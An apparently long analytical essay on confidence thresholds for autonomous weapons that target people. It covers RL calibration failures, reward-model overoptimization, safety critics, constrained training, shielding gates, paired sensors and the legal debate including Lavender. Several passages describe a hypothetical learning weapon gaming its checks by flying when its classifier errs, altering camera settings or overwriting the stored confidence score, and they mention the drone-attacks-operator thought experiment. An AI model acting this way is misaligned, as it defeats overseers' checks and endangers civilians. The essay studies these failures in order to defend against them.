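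In Bereket and Leskovec's tests on artificial data, GRPO had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.24, while PPO and RLOO were at 0.005 or below. On the results of a genetics experiment, GRPO's ECE was 0.29 and the others' was at most 0.04. Accuracy was almost the same for all three. GRPO was overconfident because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which shrinks the penalty for being confidently wrong once most predictions are above 0.5. When Bereket and Leskovec removed this division, GRPO was well calibrated too. With it, the model trained on artificial data gave 0.99, the highest available probability, to every category whose true probability was above 0.5. A weapon trained this way would give each person in a group a 0.99 probability of being a lawful target even if only 60% of them were.

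The same division can cancel the penalty proposed by Kalai and colleagues. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets four right. After the division, each right answer counts as +1 and each wrong answer as −1, whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 19. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) say this is why an earlier attempt produced a model that ignored the confidence target in its instructions. They removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties as training went on.

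When He and colleagues raised the target from 0.1 to 0.9, a version of their model with 4 billion parameters went from declining 19% of questions to declining 49%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of 90%. If a weapon with τ at 0.90 fell short by as much, almost one in five of its attacks would be wrongful instead of one in ten or fewer. A larger model came much closer to its targets when all the questions were pooled, but it missed them badly on two sets that test knowledge of facts. It was therefore least reliable where its knowledge was weakest, which for a weapon might mean in an unfamiliar region.

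A system with a low calibration error may still produce scores that are little help in judging individual cases. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models whose expected calibration error fell when training rewarded calibration, but whose confidence stayed bunched at a few high values and separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Their scores were right on average, like those of the classifier that gave every man in the evacuated street 0.95.

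### When the classifier is frozen

Engineers can train the classifier separately and then freeze it, so that mission training cannot change it. The same image then always gets the same score. But mission training can still change which images the classifier receives.

In another invented example, a drone that flies by day finds 100 people a week who reach the threshold τ of 0.95, of whom 95 are fighters. At dusk, long shadows make tools look like rifles and raise almost everyone's score, so 300 people reach τ, of whom 260 are fighters. If *d* is 0.2, the trainers count only one of the 5 civilians engaged by day and 8 of the 40 engaged at dusk. With H at 19B, a week of daytime flights earns 95B − 19B = 76B and a week of dusk flights earns 260B − 8 × 19B = 108B, so training favours dusk. The classifier has not changed, but the share of wrongful engagements has risen from 5% to 13%. If the trainers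 had counted every civilian, dusk would have lost 500B and daytime would have broken even.

This weapon has learned to fly at times when its scores are wrong, whereas the one in the earlier example, which stopped after a single high pass, had accurate scores but avoided collecting better evidence.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this kind of learning can go. A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers then hold it fixed and train a language model to produce answers that it scores highly. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, as the true standard for comparison. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its outputs, and then optimised answers against one small model at a time, either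 by reinforcement learning or by sampling *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

The small model's score went on rising throughout. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, with either method. For the method that keeps the best of *n* answers, the true score fits the formula

*R* = *x*(α − β*x*),

where *x* measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from their starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. *R* is highest at *x* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at *x* = α/β, which is twice as far. Between those two points, anyone who watched only the small model's score would have seen steady improvement.

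Random noise in the small model's scores, the source of the optimizer's curse, would explain only part of this. With ordinary noise, more selection should still bring some real improvement. Gao and colleagues conclude from the fall that either the noise was not ordinary or something else also contributed. One possibility is that optimisation found answers the small model systematically misjudged, as in the example of the drone at dusk.

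Larger reward models with more training data gave better results, while those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the reward model more than a smaller one did. This suggests that improving the classifier would help and that a more capable policy would not necessarily exploit it more, though the experiment compared only two sizes of language model.

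*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, and finds that a formula from the 2022 paper also fits them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that making cautious adjustments to the estimated reward or combining several reward models can reduce the damage.

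Training probably puts less pressure on a frozen classifier in a weapon than it put on the reward models in these experiments. A language model's reward rose with every increase in the reward model's score, whereas a weapon gets no extra reward for raising a man's score from 0.96 to 0.99 once he is above the threshold. The weapon's reward also depends on what happens after the attack, so flying at dusk stops increasing it if enough of the people the weapon finds are later recorded as civilians.

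### Simulated robots with a learned safety check

Research on simulated robots is a closer match in design. A safety critic is a network that learns to predict whether an action will lead to failure, such as a fall or a collision. In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), the critic learns first and then restrains the robot while the robot learns a new task, much as a frozen classifier would restrain a weapon's policy.

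Researchers in this field worry most about critics that underestimate danger. According to *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), a robot still behaves as it should if its reward estimates are wrong but rank the actions correctly, whereas an estimate of danger that is too low may lead it to break the safety limit. The paper therefore trains several critics and uses a deliberately high estimate of danger, which also rules out some safe behaviour. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) likewise uses a deliberately cautious critic, and proves a limit on the probability of catastrophic failure at every stage of training. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) also treats the critic as imperfect, and corrects it together with the robot's policy whenever a new failure is found.

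A learned safety check can also err in the safe direction. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), an evaluator labels stretches of a simulated agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. A classifier learns from these labels and counts a moment as unsafe if its probability of being safe is below one half. The paper proves that, in theory, this method can overstate the danger but never understate it, so an agent that is safe by the classifier's count is also safe by the evaluator's. This supports using a separately trained classifier. But the result depends on accurate labels, and an army's records of whom it killed may understate the harm to civilians.

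### When the dead are recorded as fighters

A classifier can become overconfident without any mission reward if its engineers update it with false records, such as the American records from Afghanistan that reportedly counted bystanders as enemies.

Suppose a weapon attacks 1,000 people, each with a score of 0.95 for being a fighter, and the score is accurate, so 50 of them are civilians. The army recognises ten of the 50 as civilians and records the other 40 as fighters. According to its records, 990 were lawful targets. Engineers who check the classifier against these records conclude that it is too cautious, and they raise the score from 0.95 to 0.99. If they correct every score in the same way, they multiply everyone's odds of being a fighter by 99/19, or about 5.2. A man whose true probability of being a fighter is about 0.78 now reaches the 0.95 threshold.

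Further rounds of correction could continue until the true probability at the threshold was 0.75. A quarter of the people at the threshold would then be civilians, but the army would recognise only a fifth of those civilians. Its records would show 5% civilians, the rate expected at a τ of 0.95, so the engineers would have no reason to suspect a problem.

The army seldom learns who the weapon spared, so it cannot use those cases to correct inflated confidence scores. If the classifier gives a farmer a 0.90 probability of being a fighter and the weapon spares him, he does not appear in the records, which contain only people who scored high enough to be attacked.

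False records also distort the mission reward more than missing ones do. If nobody learns of a civilian's death, the software earns nothing for it. If the army records him as a fighter, the software earns B. With *d* at 0.2, these false records lower the break-even probability from 0.79 to 0.75, the same level at which corrections to the classifier would stop. With *d* at 0.04, killing a civilian earns an average of 0.96B − 0.04 × 19B = 0.2B, so attacking has a positive expected reward no matter who the person is. At a cost ratio of 19 to 1, this happens whenever the army recognises fewer than one in 20 of the civilians it kills.

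### Interfering with the sensor or the stored score

Targeting software that also controls the camera may affect its own confidence scores. If a particular exposure or zoom makes people look more like the fighters in the training data, the weapon could learn by trial and error to use that setting, even though the picture contains less information. This resembles choosing to fly at dusk, except that the weapon creates the poor conditions itself.

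A different kind of failure is possible if the learning system can write to the memory that holds the classifier's score. If its random variation ever put a value above τ there, training would reward the change. The weapon's log would then show 0.99 for every attack, and investigators would need the original images to discover that the classifier had produced different scores. Even an accurate classifier cannot prevent this, because it depends on which parts of the machine the learning system can access.

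The 2023 story of a military drone that attacked its operator for keeping it from its targets was a thought experiment, not a test.

### The case for doubting the danger

A sceptic can fairly object that a classifier trained separately and then frozen has no incentive of its own to inflate its confidence, because it only turns an image into a number and is not rewarded when the weapon attacks. Many weapons might also have no mission reward. If engineers write the search rules by hand and train the classifier only on labelled images, mission training cannot distort the scores, although false field records still can.

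Even if an army uses trial-and-error training, most of it would probably take place in a simulator, because nobody can let a weapon learn by attacking real people. A simulator has a record of which figures are civilians, so it can count every civilian the weapon kills. If *d* is 1 and the reward uses the same cost ratio as τ, the system gains no reward by inflating its confidence. This reply is strong only if the simulator includes enough realistic civilians. If the simulated town has no armed herders, for example, the software never loses reward for attacking one.

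Testing would also catch some inflation. In the earlier example, the scores of 300 people rose to 0.95, but only 255 of them, or 85%, were fighters. Testers who knew each person's true status would see the gap between 85% and 95%. But they would have to test the classifier after the mission training and under the conditions the policy has learned to choose. A test in daylight, for example, would not have revealed the drone's errors at dusk.

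Experiments on language models are weak evidence about weapons. A language model states its confidence in text, while an image classifier calculates its score directly and usually learns from labelled examples. The model that Damani and colleagues used was also badly calibrated before they rewarded it, with an ECE of 0.53. The experiments show that rewarding success without rewarding accurate confidence can leave a system certain of nearly everything, and that small choices in the training algorithm can cause the same failure even with a sound reward. They don't show how often this would happen in a weapon, or how large the effect would be.

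There is no known public test of this on a weapon. Designing one in a simulator would not be difficult. Engineers could train the same policy twice with a threshold τ of 0.95, counting every civilian death in one run and a fifth of them in the other, then compare the share of lawful targets among the people for whom the system's confidence reached the threshold.

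## Keeping the threshold out of the learning system's reach

Engineers who want τ to hold despite the mission reward can change what the system is trained to optimise, or they can keep the decision to attack outside the part of the system that learns. The first approach either penalises harm to civilians or sets a limit on it.

### A penalty and a limit

Let *M* be the reward from one mission and *C* the number of civilians the weapon attacks on it, and let E[ ] stand for the average over many missions. The penalised objective is

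maximise E[*M*] − λE[*C*],

where λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the penalty for each civilian. The constrained objective is

maximise E[*M*] subject to E[*C*] ≤ *L*,

where *L* is the highest average that operators will accept.

Under the first objective, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any violation. In an invented example, killing an ordinary fighter earns 1 unit and the penalty λ for killing a civilian is 19, which sets τ at 0.95. Planners then add a reward of 400 for killing an enemy commander. A man on the road is 5% likely to be that commander and is otherwise a civilian. The expected reward for attacking him is 0.05 × 400 = 20 and the expected penalty is 0.95 × 19 = 18.05, so training favours the attack even though he is 95% likely to be a civilian and λ has not changed. To prevent this, engineers would have to raise λ whenever someone raised a reward.

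No reward can change *L* in the second objective, but *L* limits an average, so safe missions can offset a dangerous one. Suppose *L* is 0.05, which allows five civilians in 100 missions. On five of the missions, the weapon finds a man like the possible commander. On each of the other 95, it finds a man who has a 95% chance of being an ordinary fighter and a 5% chance of being a civilian.

| Plan | Expected civilians attacked | Expected reward |
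|---|---|---|
| Attack the 95 probable fighters | 4.75 | 90.25 |
| Attack the five possible commanders and five of the probable fighters | 5.00 | 104.75 |

The second plan meets the limit and scores higher, so a system that solved the constrained problem perfectly would choose it, attacking five men who are each 95% likely to be civilians and sparing 90 men who are each 95% likely to be fighters.

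Operators can avoid this by applying the limit to each attack separately, so that the weapon may not attack anyone who is more than 5% likely to be a civilian. This is the same as setting the engagement threshold τ to 0.95. Researchers call a limit that applies in every situation a state-wise constraint, and it is harder to train for than a limit on an average.

### Learning the price of a violation

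The usual way to train a system under a limit is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit back into a penalty and adjusts the penalty as training proceeds. The system learns to maximise E[*M*] − λ(E[*C*] − *L*), and after each round the training program sets

new λ = old λ + *a*(average number of civilians attacked − *L*),

without letting λ fall below zero. The number *a* controls the size of each step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint, which rises when harm is above the limit and can fall when the system is cautious.

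In the 100 missions above, suppose λ starts at 0, *a* is 100, and the weapon adapts fully to each new λ. For the first five rounds it attacks everyone, including 9.5 civilians on average, almost twice the limit. λ rises by 4.5 a round until it reaches 22.5. No attack is worthwhile at that penalty, so in the sixth round the weapon attacks nobody, and λ falls to 17.5. In the seventh round it attacks everyone again. A smaller *a* would reduce the swings but keep the weapon above the limit for longer. If training did settle, λ would be 19, the same penalty that favoured attacking the possible commander.

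*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces such swings to the delay between a change in the system's behaviour and the resulting change in the penalty. One remedy uses a standard engineering controller that also responds to the current violation and how fast it is changing. Zhang and colleagues write that in practice this often does no better than the plain method. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller and reports smaller swings, but only in simulation.

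A state-wise constraint needs a separate penalty weight for every situation, so researchers train a second network to set the weights. This can make the swings in training worse. The network may set the weight too high for safe situations that resemble dangerous ones, and it may stop giving the right weight to a danger that the system no longer encounters. After a long period of training on the coast, for example, a weapon's network could set too low a weight for attacking herders. Zhang and colleagues add an immediate penalty that grows with the square of the violation, and in their own tests this gave steadier training and better results than rival methods.

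### What constrained training has achieved

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) showed how sensitive a robot's behavior can be to the size of a fixed penalty. A simulated four-legged robot was rewarded for running in a wide circle but required to stay inside a narrower safe area. With a penalty of 1, the robot earned its reward but far exceeded the safety limit, while with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

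They also tested a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty for exceeding the limit during training. It usually met the limit by the end of training but often broke it earlier. Starting with a very high penalty kept simpler robots within the limit but substantially reduced their reward. Achiam and colleagues argued that even a high starting penalty would not work in general, because the penalty falls while the robot is harmless and may be too low when it suddenly learns something new. Their own method, CPO, calculates the penalty from scratch at every step and keeps each change in behaviour small. It stayed close to the limit throughout, though the theory behind it allows some excess.

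All these methods limit an average, which can hide large harms in a few runs. *BCPPO* (2026) gives the example of a system that does no harm in 95% of its runs. This system meets the limit as long as the harm in each remaining run is no more than 20 times the limit.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained simulated robots to reach goals among hazards, with a limit of 25 violations per run on average. They then calculated the average number of violations in the worst 10% of runs. The table shows three of the five methods they compared on one task.

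| Method | Reward | Average violations | Average in the worst 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO met the limit on average, but it earned little reward, and its worst runs still exceeded the limit more than fivefold. Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint, some aimed directly at the worst runs. The reward fell to almost nothing before the worst runs came within the limit.

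Results were much better on another group of tasks, where robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit. Several methods kept even the worst runs within the limit and still earned a good reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this is possible where runs that are both safe and successful are common. They present this as a pattern across eight tasks and not as a proven cause. If the pattern holds for weapons, training might produce acceptable behaviour over a trench line that civilians left months ago but not in a market.

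Violations during training kill nobody in a simulator, but they matter if the weapon keeps learning in the field or if engineers stop training in a round when the penalty for harm is too low. The limit also applies only to the harm that trainers record. If they record a fifth of civilian deaths, a limit of 0.05 recorded deaths per mission permits 0.25 actual deaths.

### A gate between the policy and the weapon

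A gate takes the decision out of training. Engineers train a classifier separately and freeze it. A component outside the learning system compares the classifier's score with τ and removes the option to attack if the score is below τ. The policy can still choose where to fly and what to look at, but it cannot fire at the possible commander with a score of 0.05, whether his death would earn 400 units of reward or 4 million.

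Computer scientists call this arrangement shielding. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the shield before training from a written safety rule and a rough model of how the surroundings can change. The shield can either limit the learner to safe actions before it chooses or replace an unsafe action after it chooses.

A shield has to act while it can still prevent the unsafe outcome. In one published example, a controller fills a 100-litre water tank through a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds and can let in 2 litres a second. The shield stops the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve could let in 6 litres before it can close. Similarly, if a missile flies for 20 seconds after release, the man it is heading for may drop his rifle and raise his hands in that time.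 If the missile can turn away, the gate should keep checking until impact. Otherwise, before permitting release, the gate has to allow for what could change during the flight.

A shield placed after the learner must also stay on once training ends. Alshiekh and colleagues describe one version in which the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one and the learner gets the reward for the replacement, so training doesn't discourage unsafe proposals. A weapon trained this way might never attack civilians while the shield is on, then begin attacking them as soon as someone removes it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), simulated agents still did their task well after researchers gradually switched off the shield, but only agents that kept the shield never broke the safety rule.

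In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers sketch a targeting system with a similar division. Learned components predict the results of each possible attack and estimate its military advantage and the harm to civilians. Explicit rules then discard every option that fails a legal test, and the system ranks the rest by military advantage. Lawyers can inspect the rules even if nobody can explain the learned components. The rules cover matters such as proportionality and treaty bans but not doubt about a person's status, so a designer would have to add a rule that applies τ. Kwik and colleagues do not claim that such a system is feasible, and they accept that telling combatants from civilians may still be very difficult.

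### When the gate's estimate is wrong

A gate guarantees that the weapon never attacks anyone who scores below τ, but not that everyone else is a lawful target. Alshiekh and colleagues prove their shield correct only for surroundings that behave as the model allows. They also assume that the shield receives accurate information about the current situation, whereas a gate on a weapon receives a classifier's guess. When the drone in the earlier example learned to fly at dusk, 300 people a week reached τ, and a gate would have allowed attacks on all of them, including 40 civilians.

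*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield for systems with unreliable classifiers. The software produces a set of plausible situations instead of a single guess, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. There may be no such action, in which case an aircraft steering itself along a taxiway, the paper's test case, would have to stop or hand over to a human. This is less of a problem for a weapon, which can nearly always hold fire. However, the shield's guarantee relies on conformal prediction and fails if the policy leads to cases unlike those in the test.

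*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) describes a later method that avoids part of this weakness by measuring the classifier's error rates separately for each true situation. A policy that encounters more civilians changes the classifier's total number of mistakes, but not the rate at which it mistakes civilians for fighters. The shield then plans for the worst error rates consistent with the test data.

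Suppose a classifier flags 950 of 1,000 fighters and 20 of 1,000 civilians in a test. At those rates, a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by 47.5. But with 95% confidence in each rate, the true rates could be as unfavourable as 93.5% for fighters and 3.1% for civilians, so the factor could be as low as 30. In a place where 30% of people are fighters, the probability that a flagged person is a fighter is 0.953 with the factor of 47.5 and 0.93 with the factor of 30. A gate that uses the lower probability, with τ at 0.95, would therefore block the attack.

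This would help with the drone at dusk only if testers had measured the error rates at dusk separately. Scarbro and Mangal also warn that the error rates themselves may change between testing and use. Their intervals allow for some change, but an enemy's new disguise could easily push the rates outside them.

### Blocking the reward from the classifier

Where the classifier and the policy share a network, engineers can stop the mission reward from training the classifier. The training program uses the reward to calculate gradients, which are the directions in which to adjust each number in the network. It can apply these gradients to the policy and discard them at the boundary with the classifier, which then learns only from labelled images. This prevents mission training from inflating the classifier's scores directly, but the policy can still learn to favour conditions in which the scores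 are wrong.

The reward can also influence the classifier through model selection. Suppose engineers train ten classifiers on labelled images alone, try each one in the weapon, and keep the one that destroys the most targets. They have probably chosen one with inflated scores, even though no gradient passed from the reward to the classifier. They should choose the classifier by its accuracy and calibration before anyone measures mission reward.

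The gate also needs its own processor and memory, so that the policy cannot overwrite the stored score.

### A second classifier on a different sensor

Suppose the weapon attacks only if two classifiers agree, one using a camera and the other an infrared sensor. Each classifier flags 95% of fighters and 2% of civilians. In the town from the earlier example, with 20 fighters and 980 civilians, 49% of the people the camera classifier flags are fighters.

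If the two classifiers' errors are independent, they both flag about 90% of fighters (0.95²) and 0.04% of civilians (0.02²). On average, the weapon then attacks 18 fighters and 0.4 civilians.

The errors may well have a common cause, as with the shovel that looked like a rifle on two cameras. The next table keeps each classifier's error rate at 2% and changes only how often the infrared classifier repeats the camera classifier's mistakes. The weapon attacks 18 fighters in every row.

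| Camera mistakes repeated in infrared | Civilians attacked | Share of people attacked who are fighters |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 0.4 | 98% |
| 5% | 1.0 | 95% |
| 10% | 2.0 | 90% |
| 25% | 4.9 | 79% |
| 50% | 9.8 | 65% |

If the second sensor repeats half of the first sensor's mistakes, it raises the share of fighters from 49% to 65% instead of 98%, so correlated errors remove two thirds of the expected gain. A repeat rate slightly above 5% is enough to keep the share below 95%.

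The consequences are worse if the software assumes that the classifiers' errors are independent. With an accurate base rate and only a camera, the weapon would hold fire on everyone in the town, because 0.49 is far below τ. Once the infrared classifier is added to protect civilians, the software assigns a probability of 0.98 to everyone both classifiers flag. If the infrared classifier repeats half of the camera's mistakes, the weapon attacks 18 fighters and ten civilians.

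Testers therefore have to measure the two classifiers together. To meet τ in the town, the rate at which both wrongly flag the same civilian must be below about 1 in 1,000. By the earlier rule of thumb, showing this requires a test on about 3,000 civilians in which the classifiers never both flag the same one. Even two classifiers with independent errors would pass that test only about three times in ten.

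Engineers can reduce the overlap by choosing sensors that measure different things, such as a camera and a radio receiver, and by training the classifiers on separately labelled data. If both train on field records that list dead civilians as fighters, they may flag the same kinds of civilian. Engineers can also keep the second classifier out of mission training, so that the policy can learn to exploit only the first one's mistakes, though the second will make some of the same mistakes.

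### Tests before use and checks afterwards

Held-out cases are labelled examples that engineers never use for training. If people outside the project keep them and score the finished weapon on them, under the conditions that the policy tends to choose, they can detect confidence inflation whatever its cause. In the earlier example, only 85% of the people scored at 0.95 were fighters because training had inflated the scores. Testers would expect to find nine civilians among 60 such people. A calibrated classifier would produce nine or more in fewer than one in 300 samples of that size.

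The test loses value if engineers see the results, adjust the weapon and try the same cases again, because they will eventually fit the weapon to those cases. The test also cannot cover people who look different from those in the held-out cases.

The gate can also enforce a fixed evidence protocol or a sequential test, so the weapon cannot attack as soon as one convenient image gives a high score. If the protocol also sets the zoom and exposure, the weapon cannot use camera settings that make tools look like rifles. The policy can still choose which streets to search and when, unless the protocol restricts those choices too.

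A shift detector inside the gate lets the weapon hold fire on unfamiliar inputs, including some that testers did not foresee. It does little to protect a herder with an ordinary rifle, because that image is familiar.

Independent checks after attacks are the main defence against false records. In the earlier example, 1,000 attacks killed 50 civilians and the army recognised only ten. Investigators who established the truth about 100 attacks would find about five civilian deaths, while the army's records would show about one. They should choose the attacks at random, since a sample of complaints would leave out victims with nobody to complain for them. They also need the original images and sources outside the army, such as relatives and hospitals, which may be impossible to reach in enemy territory. Their findings can correct the classifier's training data and the mission reward, but only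 after people have died. Because the investigations cover only attacks, they provide no data on the people the weapon spared.

In the table below, "prevents" means the safeguard stops the failure if engineers build it properly, "reduces" means some cases remain, and "reveals" means people can find and correct the failure. A dash means little or no effect. The gate is assumed to have a frozen classifier and its own memory.

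| Failure | Gate | Second sensor | Held-out cases | Fixed evidence | Checks after attacks | Hold fire if unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large reward outweighs the penalty for a civilian | Prevents | – | – | – | Reveals | – |
| Mission training inflates the scores | Prevents | Reduces | Reveals | – | Reveals | – |
| The policy seeks conditions in which the classifier errs | – | Reduces | Reveals, if tested there | Reduces | Reveals | Reduces |
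| The weapon stops looking as soon as it reaches τ | – | Reduces | – | Prevents | – | – |
| The policy changes the camera settings | – | Reduces | Reveals | Prevents | Reveals | Reduces |
| The policy overwrites the stored score | Prevents | – | Reveals | – | Reveals | – |
| Engineers retrain on false field records | – | – | Reveals, if the labels are sound | – | Reduces | – |
| People's appearance changes | – | Reduces | – | – | Reveals | Reduces |
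| The assumed base rate is too high | – | – | – | – | Reveals | – |

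## Who sets the threshold and who answers for its errors

A gate can enforce τ, but people must choose its value before the weapon detects anyone. At that point they know the area, the season and the classifier's test results, but nothing about the particular people the classifier will score.

### Who could choose the value

The developer could be the first to set the threshold. The software can't run without a cut-off, so a contractor's engineers may put in a default that nobody revisits. They know the classifier best, but they don't know where an army will use it, and they have no authority to decide how to weigh a civilian's death against a missed target.

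A weapons reviewer could also limit the value of τ. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. According to the ICRC, reviewers must be satisfied that the weapon's normal or expected use is lawful, which requires them to understand and predict what it will do. They might approve a weapon only for use in daylight with τ at 0.95 or above.

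The ICRC adds that a state must review a weapon again after any modification that alters its function or affects what it does, including changes produced by machine learning. Lowering the confidence threshold τ from 0.95 to 0.80 seems to require a new review, since it raises a calibrated classifier's error rate at the threshold from 5% to 20%.

A government could set a minimum threshold for all its forces, much as its manual already sets a standard of doubt in words. A commander could then choose a higher value for each mission. Manufacturers may prefer to leave such choices to their customers. Sari reports that the maker of the SPICE-250 bomb, when asked whether the bomb may attack something else if it cannot find its assigned target, said this was a matter for the user's policy and rules of engagement.

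The duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought that only the higher levels of command could realistically fulfil it. The British manual now extends it to any soldier with discretion over how to carry out the attack, so a lieutenant who can change τ on a tablet shares the duty. If the factory has locked τ, the lieutenant has no discretion over it, but his commander still decides whether to use the weapon in that place and so needs to know what τ is. The duty probably doesn't extend to the engineers who locked it, because they didn't plan any particular attack.

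If the weapon can change its own τ, as Schmitt and Thurnher imagined, humans no longer choose the threshold. Sari warns that if a system adjusts its own thresholds of certainty, it becomes hard to tell whether it is applying its operators' legal classification or making a new one.

### Lavender and the movable cut-off

The most widely discussed report of a movable cut-off concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an article for the Israeli magazine +972, that the army had used it to mark tens of thousands of people as suspects for assassination. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the claims, Lavender rated people from 1 to 100 and marked up to 37,000 of them. Ynetnews reports that, according to the sources, an intelligence unit checked a random sample and concluded that the system was 90% accurate, and that the army then approved its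 extensive use.

One officer told the magazine that the total kept changing with the army's threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. When the definition was broader, he said, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

If 90% of 37,000 marked people were operatives, 3,700 were not. But when analysts check a sample, they measure accuracy only at the cut-off then in use. In a hypothetical case, 20,000 people score above the first cut-off and 90% of them are operatives. The army then lowers the cut-off and adds 17,000 people, of whom 70% are operatives. The list now contains 7,100 people who are not operatives, and its accuracy has fallen to 81%, though officers may still quote 90%. Even an accurate list of Hamas members would not be a list of lawful targets, because some members do civilian work.

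Human review was supposed to catch such errors. A source quoted in Longreads (2024) described the reviewers as a "rubber stamp" and said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that it was a man. Such a review resembles a second classifier that repeats nearly all of the first one's mistakes. If 95% of the 3,700 people wrongly marked were men, it would remove the 185 who were not and leave 3,515.

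The Israeli military denies this account. The IDF told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

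The sources were unnamed, and Fortune could not verify their claims. Neither the ratings nor the sample is public, so outsiders cannot check the 90% figure or find out how often the cut-off moved. Lavender therefore illustrates what a movable cut-off can do, but it provides no reliable error rate.

On either account, Lavender advised people and was not an autonomous weapon. It would also fall outside the definition in the "rolling text", the draft rules that a United Nations expert group has been revising, because people decided whom to attack. Sari reports that some delegations object that a system could fall outside the rules merely because a person approves whatever it proposes. He considers the concern valid and would address it by defining target selection broadly.

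### Whether people may delegate the judgement

The ICRC holds that only people may judge whether an attack is lawful, and its position paper of October 2025, updated in March 2026, applies this view to doubt about civilian status. It says nobody can reduce such doubt to "mathematical formulae or numerical values" for a weapon's target profile. Its example is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He is taking a direct part in hostilities if he means to help the enemy, but he remains protected if he means to sell the weapons for his own gain, and a camera would record the same theft in either case.

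Because nobody intervenes after activation, the ICRC concludes that commanders must assess every possible strike beforehand, for the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. They can do this only if its targets, duration and location are strictly limited. The ICRC doubts that any such limits would work for people, whose status can change within seconds. Engineers would even have to decide which meaning of a white flag to program, because Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium take it as surrender.

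Sari replies that operators and machines can divide the work of verification, as they do with the Harpy. If the law required humans to do all of it, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, because operators cannot confirm a particular target before the weapon finds it. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but neither the ICRC nor most states do.

This is a strong objection to a general ban on delegation, but a weaker one to the ICRC's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. A commander who sends a weapon against warships in a closed stretch of sea can judge in advance that anything it recognises will be a lawful target. But when the targets are people, a commander who sets τ at 0.95 knows in advance that about one in 20 of those scored exactly at the threshold will not be lawful targets.

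Sari can answer that the duty to verify is an obligation of conduct, and that a rifleman isn't certain either. But the rifleman can see the man he is unsure about, while the commander has accepted an error rate for people nobody has looked at. Also requiring evidence about each individual, as in the evacuated street, would narrow this difference but not remove it.

States can have reason to prohibit delegation even if it is lawful now. The ICRC points to landmines, which it regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons. States restricted them in 1980 and again in 1996. In 1997 most states decided that restrictions were not enough and banned anti-personnel mines, but not anti-vehicle mines. States could treat autonomous weapons in the same way, whatever they think of Sari's reading of the present law.

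### Precautions when software helps to verify a target

Sari thinks the law requires commanders, other things being equal, to involve people in verifying a target when people can feasibly do so with more confidence than the machine. A drone following a man asleep in a lorry can wait for an analyst if its radio link is working. If the link is down and the man is aiming a rocket, waiting may lose the whole military advantage. Sari would then allow the machine to act alone if it can verify targets well enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

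The ICRC takes the stricter view that technical features such as a self-deactivation mechanism do not alone satisfy the duty to take precautions, and that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse a failure to take precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a remotely piloted drone could do the same job and let someone call off the attack, the commander may have to use the drone instead.

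Where software only advises, analysts have to verify its advice. The first feasible precaution in the American manual is to review the accuracy and reliability of the information behind a proposed target. For a confidence score, this means looking up how the classifier performed in similar conditions, since a score of 0.97 is not evidence of its own reliability. Denmark's manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of one another. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, the attacker must also keep reassessing a person on an approved target list until the attack. A 20-second check of a person's sex would fall far short of these standards.

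An autonomous weapon must also account for bystanders, and Sari notes that nobody can estimate the harm to them until the weapon has chosen a target. The weapon could send its images back to a person, make the estimate itself, or break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians nearby. Breaking off requires the least advanced technology and, like the presumption, favors holding fire, but it would make the weapon much less useful in a town.

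### Errors someone accepted and errors nobody chose

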